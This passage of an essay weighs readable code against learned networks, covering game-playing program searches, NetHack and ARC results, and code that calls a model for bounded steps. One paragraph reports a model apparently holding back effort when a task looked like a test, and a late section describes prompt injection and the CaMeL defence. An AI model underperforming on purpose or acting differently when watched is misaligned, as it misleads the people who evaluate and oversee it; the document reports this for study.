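The blogger 1a3orn argued in 2023 that any model that predicts all kinds of human text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to interpret, even if it weren't made of matrices. Such a model has to represent whatever people write about, including things that exist, might exist or couldn't exist. 1a3orn also considers matrices easier to study than the known alternatives. Researchers can copy a network, stop it at any point and read every number in it, but they can't do any of this with a brain.

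Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asks where an alternative system would store the fact that tires are usually black. If programmers write it into the source code, they must also write in facts about muddy tires, tires of other colors and everything else, as in Cyc, and the code becomes too long to understand. If the system learns the fact, its source code can be short and clear, but so was the code that trained GPT-3. The difficulty is then in understanding what the system learned, and calling it a causal graph doesn't make that easier. A statement that node 484,280,985 connects to node 687,664,334 with a certain strength is no clearer than a parameter.

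Wentworth (2022) makes a related point in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* with a well-known diagram. In it, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a sidewalk wet and therefore slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand because its nodes have familiar names, but the names don't affect the program that uses it. If random strings replaced "rain" and "sprinkler", the program would behave exactly as before, and a reader would have to work out what each node stood for. The names can also mislead, because nothing guarantees that a node called "tree" responds to trees.

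This applies to ordinary code too. A function called `user_is_upset` may only detect exclamation marks. But the programmer can test whether it does what its name says, and a reviewer can reject it if it doesn't. Wentworth's argument is strongest against models with learned, unnamed parts, and weaker against code that people or models write and check one function at a time.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post objected that interpretability also depends on size. A method that solves a problem with five unlabelled numbers is easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, but neither is readable if the choice is between a trillion and a quadrillion. On this view, logic and causal models look clear mainly because people have used them for small problems.

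Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but expects that it would learn and modify itself until it was unreadable and resembled noise. One of his reasons is Legg's theorem, and another is that a perfectly compressed description has no pattern left for a reader to use. He adds that starting from a short program may not make the result any safer.

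The last reason shows that compactness and readability can conflict. A telephone directory in alphabetical order is easy to use partly because it wastes space. Comments, descriptive names and repeated headings also make code easier to read but add length, so a readable program will usually be longer than the shortest one that does the same job.

Thane Ruthenis, who is working on ways to build readable models of the world, argues that a complex model can still be readable, because even a very long description can be well organized. Wikipedia contains far more than anyone can keep in mind, yet people use it easily because they look up one article at a time. Ruthenis expects that knowledge of the world can be divided into modules in the same way.

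ARC's tiny networks provide the best evidence that some of the difficulty comes from networks themselves. Finding the second largest of ten numbers involves almost none of the world's complexity, yet ARC's researchers could explain only part of a network that does it. Researchers who study larger networks report similar problems. For example, a network may use the same units for several unrelated concepts, where a competent programmer would use separate variables.

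As 1a3orn rightly argues, the existence of a readable equivalent doesn't mean researchers can skip networks and write it directly, because they may be unable to find it. Researchers can convert many networks into decision trees, which are nested if-then questions, without changing any outputs. But the tree may be astronomically large, and a program that learned trees directly might never have found it. 1a3orn's critics and supporters can both accept this and still disagree about whether understanding a network first would make the search feasible.

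The best argument for plain code is that building a property into a program can be easier than checking for it afterwards. For example, programmers can easily ensure that a program will stop by giving every loop a fixed limit, as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory requires, but it may be impossible to find out whether an arbitrary finished program stops. Constructability applies the same principle to readability by rejecting unclear code before it enters the program instead of trying to explain it later. It is still unclear how much ability the rejected code would have contributed. In the flower experiment, the restriction lowered performance by 16 percentage points.

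The two sides are partly explaining different things. Much of a language system's size comes from how much there is to know about the world. But some of its unreadability comes from the tangled way training stores that knowledge, and building the system differently might avoid this. Nobody has built a readable system with GPT-4's command of language, so we don't know how much of the difficulty would remain.

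### What cheaper programmers change

The human labour required used to be reason enough not to write a program of 100 million lines. At 10,000 finished lines per programmer per year, writing one would take 10,000 person-years, five times Liu's estimate for Cyc. In 2024, Gédéon and Segerie could only predict that models would soon do such work.

By 2026, models could write complete programs of moderate size with little help. In an experiment republished by the Lifeboat Foundation, two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each had to write a chess engine from scratch in various programming languages. They produced playable engines even in Brainfuck, a notoriously difficult language with only eight commands, and in LaTeX, a typesetting language. When models can do this, the labour of typing out rules is almost irrelevant.

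But chess engines are a familiar subject, and the agents' training text presumably described how they work. Writing a program for open conversation would instead require a model to discover knowledge that nobody has put into words.

*Frontier coding agents can now implement an AlphaZero* (2026) describes another experiment, in which the agents had to build a system that teaches itself a game the way AlphaZero did. No leading agent could do this reliably in January 2026, but within months the task was almost too easy to be a useful test. This is impressive programming, but the result is the kind of program Sutton recommends, with short code and the skill stored in learned parameters. Better coding models make both readable programs and unreadable learners easier to build, so they don't by themselves give readable programs an advantage.

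The saving is also much smaller for review. If a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour for 1,800 hours a year, reading 100 million lines once takes about 185 person-years, and every large reorganization requires rereading much of the code. Models can do most of this reading, but then people have to trust the models. Programmers have long held contests to write innocent-looking code that does something harmful, which suggests that a capable author can get such code past a reader.

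In the AlphaZero test, GPT-5.4 consistently used far less of its allotted time than the other models. It used much more when the researchers gave it shorter instructions that sounded less like a test. This is consistent with the model deliberately holding back, though it doesn't prove it. Holding back would be a concern in constructability, where the same kind of model would decide which failures to fix and how thoroughly.

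Formal verification can replace some of the reading. The programmer states a property precisely, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program has it. A reviewer then only has to read the statement of the property, however long the code and the proof are. The chess experiment included an engine in Rocq, a language designed for such proofs. Writing an engine in Rocq doesn't prove anything about how well it plays, but a programmer could use Rocq to prove that the engine never makes an illegal move, because the rules of chess fit on a few pages.

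Similarly, a proof could establish some properties of a conversational program, such as that it always replies or that it never sends a user's address to anyone else. But it can't establish that the replies are suitable until somebody has defined "suitable" for cases like the woman whose brother went quiet at dinner. A definition that covered every such case would need much of the knowledge that the program itself needs, so the specification would be long too.

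Even an unlimited number of programmers would need a way to tell which changes are improvements. Stockfish's developers could detect a loss of 2 Elo points because a computer can play 100,000 games and count the results. Changes to a conversational program would have to be judged by people, who are slow, or by language models, whose criteria are stored in parameters that nobody can read.

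## When an agent's whole policy can be written as code

Games are a good place to look for compact programs that play as well as neural networks do, because a computer can easily score every change to a program, as it did for the chess engine Stockfish.

A program that plays a game is an agent because it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Its policy determines the next action from what it has seen so far. "If the room is below 19 degrees, switch the heating on" is a complete policy for a thermostat. How long a policy has to be depends largely on how much of the past it must take into account.

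### Forty cases or a million

Suppose an office agent has to order a replacement part for a machine. The job takes ten steps, such as asking for a quote, getting approval and booking a delivery. Each step can end in four ways: it succeeds, somebody refuses, somebody asks for more information, or nobody replies. If the agent can deal with each outcome on the spot, for instance by sending a reminder when nobody replies, a programmer has to write 10 × 4 = 40 handlers. If the right response depends on everything that has happened, the program may have to tell apart

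4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

different histories by the end of the job.

Most jobs fall somewhere between, because only part of the past still matters.

| The right response depends on | Cases |
|---|---|
| The current step and its outcome | 40 |
| The same, plus two yes-or-no facts, such as whether the company has already paid | 160 |
| The whole history | 1,048,576 |

A programmer can therefore keep a policy short by finding a complete state description, which records every fact about the past that can still affect the right choice. In chess, this description fits on one line and gives the position of every piece, whose turn it is, and a few details such as whether each king may still castle. For the office job, nobody knows in advance which facts to record. The programmer may write code that records payments but not the supplier's request, in step three, that all further messages go to a colleague.

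The calculation also leaves out outcomes that nobody listed. For example, the supplier might reply that it has closed down and recommend a competitor. If 2% of steps end in an unlisted outcome, 82% of ten-step jobs will have no such outcome, compared with only 13% of hundred-step jobs.

### Policies for small games

At Google DeepMind, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had a language model write programs for text versions of board games, card games and puzzles. They began with legality, because language models often attempt moves that the rules forbid. In one chess contest, illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers used the same model to write code that would catch such moves:

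1. The model writes two Python functions. One proposes a move, and the other checks whether a given move is legal.
2. The code plays ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps. A run stops at the first illegal move or crash.
3. The model receives up to five of the failures, with error messages, and revises the code.
4. The search keeps the earlier versions in a tree and chooses which one to revise next by Thompson sampling, a method that mostly picks versions that have done well but sometimes tries others.
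5. The search ends when every move is legal or time runs out.

For the 32 games studied most closely, the search took 14.5 rounds on average, though chess took 64. In new test runs, every move was legal in all 145 games. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the moves and the code only checked them, some illegal moves got through in seven of 16 one-player games, including 3.4% of moves in the fifteen puzzle. A language model may attempt moves that never came up in the code's practice games.

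Lou and colleagues then ran a similar search for complete policies, programs that play without a language model, in the 16 one-player games. A program scored 0 if it made an illegal move and otherwise 0.5 + 0.5r, where r was its reward in the game, from 0 to 1. After an average of 89 rounds of search, they compared the finished programs with language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting.

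| Game | Python policy | GPT-5.2-High | Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 1.000 | 0.429 | 0.325 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 | 0.107 |
| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 | 0.215 |
| Sokoban | 0.850 | 0.867 | 0.700 |
| Secretary | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.550 |
| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.637 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 | 0.410 |
| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 | 0.398 |
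| Average of the other eight | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.927 |
| Average of all 16 | 0.870 | 0.844 | 0.673 |

The programs' lead over GPT-5.2-High is small. They won three games, lost five and tied eight, and without Peg Jump they would have come second. GPT-5.2-High also played each game only five times. The programs' lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that wrote them, is much larger. During the search, the model could make many attempts, see how each one scored and keep the best, but when it played the games itself, it had to get each move right the first time. The finished programs also cost almost nothing to run, while testing the two GPT-5.2 settings cost about $640.

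The worst result was in Bandit, where a player has to work out from past payouts which of several options is best. Textbooks have included short, effective strategies for this problem for decades, so the score was probably low because the search missed them rather than because the task needs a long program.

The programs are also readable. The one for Minesweeper opens near the middle of the board, then marks the squares it can deduce are safe or mined. When it can deduce nothing more, it guesses the square with the lowest estimated risk. For squares that touch no revealed number, the estimate assumes that the board has ten mines, which a code comment calls a common setup. That would be wrong on a board with 40 mines, but a reader can find the line and change it.

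Lou and colleagues left out nine games whose moves are free text or dialogue, such as Mafia, in which players persuade one another to make false accusations. Those are the games most like open conversation. They also tried complete policies only for one-player games. Playing well against an opponent usually requires looking ahead, which needs code that simulates the game as well as code that chooses moves. Each program plays only one game, so the search has to be run again for every new game.

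### NetHack

NetHack is a much harder test. The player must explore a randomly generated dungeon, take an amulet from the bottom, some 50 levels down, and carry it back out. The game has hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, and a player whose character dies has to start again in a new dungeon.

The NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge was open to both handwritten and trained agents. Handwritten programs took the first three places, according to the organizers' report, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022). The best program's median score was nearly three times that of the best entry with a neural network, which also relied heavily on handwritten rules. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) put the gap at more than four times, perhaps because they left out entries that combined neural networks with handwritten rules.

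The winner, AutoAscend, keeps a record of the map, the monsters and the character's belongings, and chooses among strategies that can interrupt one another. Exploration gives way to combat when a monster appears, and combat gives way to emergency healing. In combat, the program scores 34 possible actions and takes the best. Its rules for food are simple:

```
1. IF   a fresh corpse is safe to eat and the character is not full
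   THEN eat it

2. IF   there is no such corpse and the character is hungry
   THEN eat rations from the bag

3. IF   the character is fainting
        and has not prayed in the last 500 turns
   THEN pray
```

Three rules like these improved performance significantly, especially for characters who fight badly. A trained network would have had to discover them from rewards that arrive thousands of steps later, and its developers had no good way to give it the advice that players have collected on the NetHack wiki. Piterbarg and colleagues later recorded AutoAscend's games, along with the strategy the program was using at each moment, and trained networks to imitate it. These networks beat earlier ones by a wide margin, but making them bigger was not enough to match AutoAscend.

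The handwritten programs were often many thousands of lines long, but they still played poorly. AutoAscend's median score of 5,300 is a little above beginner level, while the average winning game by a person scores 6.98 million. As with XCON's cabinets, a sensible rule about one danger made another worse. Some agents in the contest stayed near the top of the dungeon to protect weak characters from dangerous monsters, and many starved, probably because they had stopped finding food.

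Bots had won older versions of NetHack without mastering it. *LuckyMera* (2023) reports that BotHack, the first bot to win, relied mostly on a loophole that the developers have since closed. Another bot won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers.

Unlike earlier networks, language models were trained on text about the game, but at first this advantage hardly helped. BALROG, a set of games for testing language models, measures progress by how far the character gets, from 0% at the start to 100% for a win.

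| Agent | Progress | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.57% | Average of five games |
| GPT-5.2 with handmade tools | 12.56% | Best of 37 games |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 20.61% | Best of five games |
| GPT-5.6 with a searchable log | 25.66% | Best first game |
| GPT-5.6 with the same log | 40.8% | Best of up to five games in the same dungeon |

The first figure comes from BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* and the others from *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The last figure overstates the agent's ability, because the agent could use what it had learned about the dungeon in earlier lives.

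GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on September 21, 2026, on its third attempt, in 37,140 turns. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this is the first recorded win by a language model agent. If every turn carried the same independent risk of a fatal mistake, an agent would need to keep that risk below about one in 54,000 to have even odds of lasting that long. Astra wrote all of its own tools, including code for the tedious parts of play, and Kenny never read that code. In January, Kenny had been convinced that a person would have to build the tools with great care. Astra could consult the game's source code, and it played a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters.

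Astra's win is not an example of a compact policy, because a language model was still making the decisions. A September study shows why winning with code alone would have been hard. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 readable Python skills for NetHack, such as exploring a level or leaving a shop, and let 14 language models choose among them. Using the skills instead of choosing every keystroke nearly tripled the models' average progress, from 0.69% to 1.98%, and cut the cost of a game by 86%. But the skills didn't cover every situation. In one game, a guard caught GPT-5 in a vault and wanted it to drop its gold, which none of the skills could do. After several useless skill calls, the model dropped the gold with individual keystrokes, walked out and went back to using skills. A policy made only of the 78 skills would have been stuck there,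 although someone could now add a skill for dropping gold.

Search offers another way to fill such gaps. In November, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) reported in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that their company's software, Antithesis, could find a winning path through nearly 80% of NetHack dungeons within five minutes. Agents write code that describes part of a strategy, and the software searches for the rest. Ryan and colleagues dismiss earlier wins by bots and models, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that depended on lucky dungeons and easy characters. But exploring many branches of a game to find one winning path is different from winning in a single life. An office agent that has emailed the wrong supplier can't go back and try another branch.

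### Short programs that took a large model to find

ARC-AGI-2, a collection of visual puzzles, makes it easier to separate a program from whoever writes it. Each puzzle shows usually two to five pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Since a grid is a table of numbers, a Python function can express the rule.

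In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes giving up on Python in 2025. His earlier system had the top score on the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. It had a language model write Python functions, test them on the examples and improve the best ones. For the second version, he kept the same kind of search but used English instructions instead of functions, because he thought the rules were now so complex that they could only be written as "unwieldy, brittle code". Copies of the model Grok 4 tested each set of instructions by following it. The new system scored 29.4%, against a previous best of 25%.

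Such instructions are short, but they need a large model to carry them out. "Move the odd shape into the corner" takes about 35 characters, and whatever follows it has to recognize shapes and decide which one is odd. In Berman's system, the knowledge needed to do this was in Grok 4's parameters.

A few months later, the AI company Imbue went back to Python. Its *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a search that starts from a function returning the grid unchanged. A model revises promising versions for up to 16 rounds, sometimes combining three of them.

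| Model | Score alone | Score with evolved Python |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% |

Imbue also tried evolving instructions in English alone, but this cost much more and did not improve results significantly. Asking the model to explain the rule in English before writing the code did seem to help.

The scoring resembles the two-part code. Accuracy on the examples counts for 90% of a function's score, and simplicity, measured by the code's length and number of constants, counts for 3%. The remaining 7% comes from a model's judgment of whether the function will work on the new grid. In one puzzle, every example has a red dividing line, but the new grids have a yellow or a green one. A function that looks for red fits every example but fails on the new grids. Imbue found that among functions that fit the examples,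 simpler ones were slightly more likely to be right about the new grid.

Berman's and Imbue's scores don't make a controlled comparison, because the models were different and Imbue used public puzzles, some of which could have been in the training text. Within Imbue's own table, the puzzles, programming language and search method stayed the same, so nearly all of the difference between 34% and 95% must come from the model that wrote the functions. The programs that Kimi K2.5 failed to find existed all along, so the limit Berman attributed to Python was a limit of the models available to write programs in 2025.

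This weakens every argument based on a failure to find a program. People wrote XCON, Cyc and A.L.I.C.E., and better writers might have needed fewer rules or found ones they missed. But the designers of ARC-AGI-2 built each puzzle around a rule, which more or less guaranteed that a short program existed. There is no similar guarantee for conversation, because nobody designed it around a rule.

Imbue's result also doesn't show that a compact program could solve ARC puzzles in general. Each function solves one puzzle, and all of them together would be useless for the next. Someone has to look at the new examples, guess the rule and write another function. Large models are the only software that does this well, and so far no one has compressed that skill into a compact program.

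Minecraft is a more extreme example. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents a single instruction, to defeat the dragon at the end of the game. The agents controlled their characters by writing programs, and they succeeded after 27 hours, 605 deaths and 2,783 programs, an average of one new program every 35 seconds. The agents acted through code, but the language model chose what to write next throughout.

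### What the games have and an office lacks

The tasks that short programs could solve had fixed rules, a state that a program could record almost completely, and a score that a computer could calculate in seconds. Each of these made the search for a program easier.

When the rules of a world are fixed, an agent can write them down and use them to plan. Fox and colleagues tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Their agent could search a log of everything that had happened. In a game about steering two blocks through a maze, it wrote a Python simulator of the maze and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, while the same agent without the log averaged 34.2%. In another game, an agent replayed every logged move through its simulator to find errors in its version of the rules, a check that works only if the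 game's rules don't change.

The log mattered because it kept facts whose importance became clear only later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports similar evidence. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% when the setup also preserved its internal reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read. The two runs differed in other ways too, but the notes may well have left out something Astra needed.

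| Task | Rules | State | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-player text games | Fixed and few | Mostly visible | Automatic |
| NetHack | Fixed, with very many interactions | Partly hidden | Automatic |
| One ARC-AGI-2 puzzle | Fixed but unstated | Complete | Automatic for the examples |
| A tax assignment | Published, but open to interpretation | Scattered over many files, with gaps | By a specialist's criteria |

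Most of the difficulty in tax work comes before the calculation, which ordinary software has done for decades using rules written by a legislature. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files, about 36 per assignment, and requires them to notice problems that the client has overlooked. Suppose a bank statement shows the same sum arriving every month from an unfamiliar name. It could be rent from an apartment the client forgot to mention, or a friend paying back a loan. A program can have rules for both, but the agent still has to notice the payments and work out which rule applies.

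The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts, though an attempt has to meet 95% of the grading criteria to pass. The best pass rate on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 tasks with verifiable outcomes from 55 lines of business, is 45.9%. These results show that language models, the most likely authors of a compact program for office work, can't yet do that work reliably themselves. They don't show that no such program exists, because both tests measured language models and nobody entered a handwritten policy.

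That alone would not prevent a search from finding a good program. Gemini 2.5 Flash was bad at Peg Jump and still wrote a program that played it perfectly, because every draft could be scored automatically by running the game. Suppose that a search for a tax program also took about 90 rounds, with ten assignments per round, and that a specialist needed two hours to grade each assignment. The grading would take 1,800 hours, or about a working year. A language model could grade faster, but if it overlooks the mysterious monthly payment when doing an assignment, it may also overlook it when grading.

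Software development falls between a game and a tax return, because an agent can use automatic tests to check whether code runs, but not whether anybody wants it. In *Astra for Coding* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher describes letting GPT-6 Astra organize its own team of agents for a weekend to explore a version of Python that handled parallel tasks and the visibility of variables differently. The agents worked for 35 hours, eight hours longer than the agents in Minecraft, and used about 4 billion tokens. By Ronacher's account, they produced a lot of code and "absolutely nothing of value". This was one person's verdict on one loosely defined project. Still, the Minecraft agents could check at any moment whether the dragon was dead, while Ronacher's had no comparable way to find out whether their new Python was any good.

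## Programs that call a model only for the steps that need one

Many office jobs consist mostly of steps that can be written as exact rules, plus one or two that require reading. A health insurer, for example, has exact rules for when it will pay for a drug, but the facts those rules depend on are scattered through a doctor's notes. A programmer can put the rules in plain code and have that code call a language model to find the facts. The code fixes the order of the steps, the conditions for moving from one to the next, and the actions the program may take. In such a call, known as a bounded model call, the model only reads or writes natural language and must answer in a form set in advance, such as a number or a yes or no.

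Such a system contains a large learned model, so unlike the Python policies for Peg Jump and Minesweeper, it is not a compact program. But the part that makes the decisions can be short enough to read.

### An insurance decision, line by line

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, describe a system in which a language model also writes the fixed code:

1. A person writes a specification that lists the steps, the facts to extract and the rules.
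2. The system chooses tested templates for routine matters such as database access, and a model writes the remaining logic, in functions of 20 to 50 lines.
3. Automatic checks look for security holes and syntax errors, run the code on test cases and compare its output with known answers. If a check fails, the model tries again with the error messages.
4. Code that passes goes into service. From then on, no model decides what happens next.

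Their main example decides whether an insurer will pay for a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for diabetes and obesity. Insurers call such a decision prior authorization. In simplified form, with line numbers added, the program is:

```
1  facts = read_chart(chart)        # the only model call
2  if facts.a1c and not 3 < facts.a1c < 20:
3      return human_review("Suspicious A1C")
4  decision = "DENIED"
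5  if facts.has_type_2_diabetes:
6      decision = "APPROVED"
7  elif facts.bmi >= 30 and facts.cheaper_drugs_failed:
8      decision = "APPROVED"
9  log(decision, version="1.0")
```

A1C is a blood test for average sugar levels, and BMI is body mass index. An auditor can check the following:

| Line | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model returns only four facts (diabetes, A1C, BMI and whether cheaper drugs failed) and can't approve or deny anything |
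| 2–3 | The limits are sensible, and an A1C outside them goes to a person |
| 4 | The insurer refuses to pay unless a later line approves the request |
| 5–6 | Type 2 diabetes is enough for approval, as the policy states |
| 7–8 | Other patients need both a BMI of at least 30 and a failed attempt with cheaper drugs |
| 9 | The log records the decision and which version of the rules produced it |

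This kind of reading reveals a mistake. The specification requires a check that the BMI, which affects the decision, is between 10 and 100. The code instead checks the A1C, which doesn't affect the decision. If the model drops a decimal point and reads a BMI of 23.0 as 230, a patient for whom cheaper drugs have failed will get an approval that the rules don't allow. The log also leaves out the four facts, so an auditor who looks at the case a year later would have to run the model on the chart again and might get a different answer.

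The listing is an illustration, so it may never have gone through the automatic checks. Still, anyone with the specification can find the missing BMI check in a few minutes.

### Invoices and function calls

Trooskens and colleagues tested the design on two public benchmarks, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the model. Five of the paper's nine authors work at XY.AI Labs, the company behind the system, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

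The first benchmark has 5,680 invoices, many badly scanned, from hundreds of vendors. A program has to find key fields, such as the invoice number and the total, and each item billed.

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Time per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Fixed code with bounded model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 seconds |
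| Model alone | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 seconds |

The first two rows give a rough idea of how much of this job is hard to do with plain code. Patterns did worst on customer names (10.1%) and sums of money (9.2%), because an invoice can contain several of each and only the context shows which one is wanted. A longer list of patterns would presumably do better, but as usual it would need more and more rules for increasingly rare layouts.

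The second and third rows have the same accuracy on key fields, so the fixed code did not help the model read them. One key field in five was still wrong. The version with fixed code did better on line items, perhaps because the code checked the form of each answer and retried when it was invalid. The 2.7 seconds is the median time. Retries on about a tenth of the invoices raised the average to 10.3 seconds.

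Each of the 400 items in the second benchmark pairs a request in English with descriptions of functions, and the right answer is a function call with the right values. For "How long is the drive from Leeds to York?", the answer might be `drive_time("Leeds", "York")`. The system compiled 384 items (96%) correctly, and the resulting programs ran in 4.5 milliseconds without calling a model.

But something still had to interpret the English requests. Trooskens and colleagues count the 16 failures as 16 out of 400 compilations, which implies that each item had its own program. If so, the model interpreted each request earlier, while writing the program, and the program only repeated the result. A program compiled for Leeds and York can't handle "I'm in Hull, can I make Whitby by noon?"

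This also changes what the savings mean. Compiling took 9,600 tokens, while the model alone used 552 per request, so compiling pays off after

9,600 / 552 ≈ 17 runs

Compiling uses 57 times fewer tokens over 1,000 runs of the same request, but 17 times more for a request made only once. The method therefore suits a nightly report much better than a conversation, in which hardly any sentence recurs exactly.

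The compiled code was also more tangled than human code. Its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code that an auditor has to follow, averaged 23.8, compared with about 8 for human code.

### Procedures that experts already follow

In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) turn procedures that specialists already use into code, often with a model's help. Alibaba, where they work, uses one such program to diagnose Java servers that run out of memory. One step copies the server's memory, which briefly freezes the server, so engineers are supposed to divert users to other machines first. The program makes the copy only once the server has no users. Before Alibaba added this check, the copy was made too early about six times a quarter, and it hasn't happened since.

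The program takes only 332 lines of code for the whole procedure. It calls a model twice, to suggest a cause and a remedy, and an engineer reviews the resulting report. The time from alert to report fell from about 30 minutes to five. These are internal figures without a control group, but they come from real work.

Qiu and colleagues also used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a program plans trips. A plan has to meet the traveler's explicit requests, such as a budget, and obey common sense, for instance by not repeating a restaurant. Their code removes restaurants already used from the list of options, so the model can't choose one again, whereas other systems put the rule in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. They report that 35.56% of plans were fully acceptable, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a team of cooperating agents built on the same model.

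That comparison is doubtful. The test supposedly covered 1,000 trips, but 35.56% is exactly 64 out of 180, and 180 is the size of the benchmark's smaller validation set. The paper also reports only 11 violations of common sense in 1,000 plans, although by its own figures more than 45% of plans broke at least one such rule. In a further experiment, other systems were given the same rules in their prompts and still scored lower than the paper's system, with ATLAS at 24.5 against 37.2. The 37.2 doesn't fit the main test, where the two rates it is supposed to average were 92.71% and 49.76%, which would give about 71. Without that discrepancy, the experiment would be good evidence that enforcing a rule in code works better than stating it in a prompt.

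The fixed program broke more of the travelers' explicit requests than ATLAS did, 336 against 265, because its code concentrated on the implied rules. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, it solved 17 of 30 tasks, while an ordinary agent solved 13. Both failed at tasks such as growing plants and working out how traits are inherited, where the next step depends on the result of the last one.

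### Steps that receive only their own inputs

An agent's prompt usually contains everything that has happened so far. When a step goes wrong, a developer may be unable to tell which earlier material caused the error. Guan, Li and colleagues (2025) designed NormCode, a planning language, to prevent this. A NormCode plan names each step's inputs, and the step receives nothing else. The plan also distinguishes steps that call a model from steps that only move data, and gives each step an address such as 1.1.2, so an auditor can look up what any step received and returned.

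Guan and colleagues demonstrated NormCode on two tasks. It ran the process that compiles its own plans, which has about 50 steps, and it added numbers of up to 150 digits without a mistake. They didn't compare it with another system on either task, and addition doesn't need a language model. The compiled plan for addition takes up 1,591 lines across two files, while most programming languages can add with a single operator. Much of that length records where each piece of data comes from and goes, so making the program auditable also made it far longer.

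They advise against using NormCode for simple questions, quick prototypes or anything that has to respond immediately.

### Plans written before anyone reads the mail

A fixed program doesn't have to exist before the user makes a request. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, produces a new one each time. Its purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page and an agent that reads the page obeys them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

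1. One model receives the user's request, but no emails, web pages or other untrusted text. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. Where a step requires reading, the interpreter calls a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. Before each action, the interpreter applies security policies that take into account where the values came from, and blocks the action if they forbid it.

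If a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting and his address is somewhere in a group chat, the program might be:

```python
messages = read_channel("general")
address = extract("Bob's email address", messages)
send(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

A malicious message in the chat could make the second model return the wrong address, which is why the policies are necessary. But it can't add a fourth line to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the message.

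For the same reason, CaMeL can't do tasks whose steps are in the untrusted text. If a user types "Do whatever Ana asks in her last email", the first model has to write the program before any model has read the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls such dependence on data the main limit on the design's usefulness.

The protection is strong, but it reduces how many ordinary tasks the system completes. *SecureClaw* (2026), a rival system's paper, reports a rerun of CaMeL on a public benchmark in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival completed 59. Some of the loss probably comes from strict policies rather than from planning ahead. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on the policy checks halved CaMeL's success on banking tasks. Better models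 may also reduce the loss. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, extended CaMeL to teams of agents and found that the restrictions tended to lower performance less with stronger models.

Foerster and colleagues also measured how CaMeL's plans change in less predictable surroundings. They compared plans for tasks with documented tools, such as a function that sends email, with plans for operating a computer through its screen.

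| Average per plan | Documented tools | Computer screen |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |

A planner that can't see the screen has to allow for a cookie banner, a browser that is already open, and a click that misses. In a typical run, about half the plan goes unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 automatically graded tasks while watching the screen. With plans written in advance, it completed 31 of them on the first attempt and 62 within five. Foerster and colleagues consider this encouraging, since many people had expected such planning to fail altogether. But the plans became four times as long and still missed many situations that arose.

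### What the audit covers

An auditor can establish which actions a fixed program can take, in what order and under what conditions. Software can do part of this work. Nikolaou and colleagues translate a CaMeL plan into a diagram of every state it can reach. A model checker, which is a program that examines every path through the diagram, then tests the plan against written rules. A rule might forbid disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path, and the planning model uses it to repair the plan before any step runs.

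None of this covers the reading. Suppose that the insurance program receives this chart:

*Mother has type 2 diabetes. A1C 5.4. BMI 27. Asks about weight loss drugs.*

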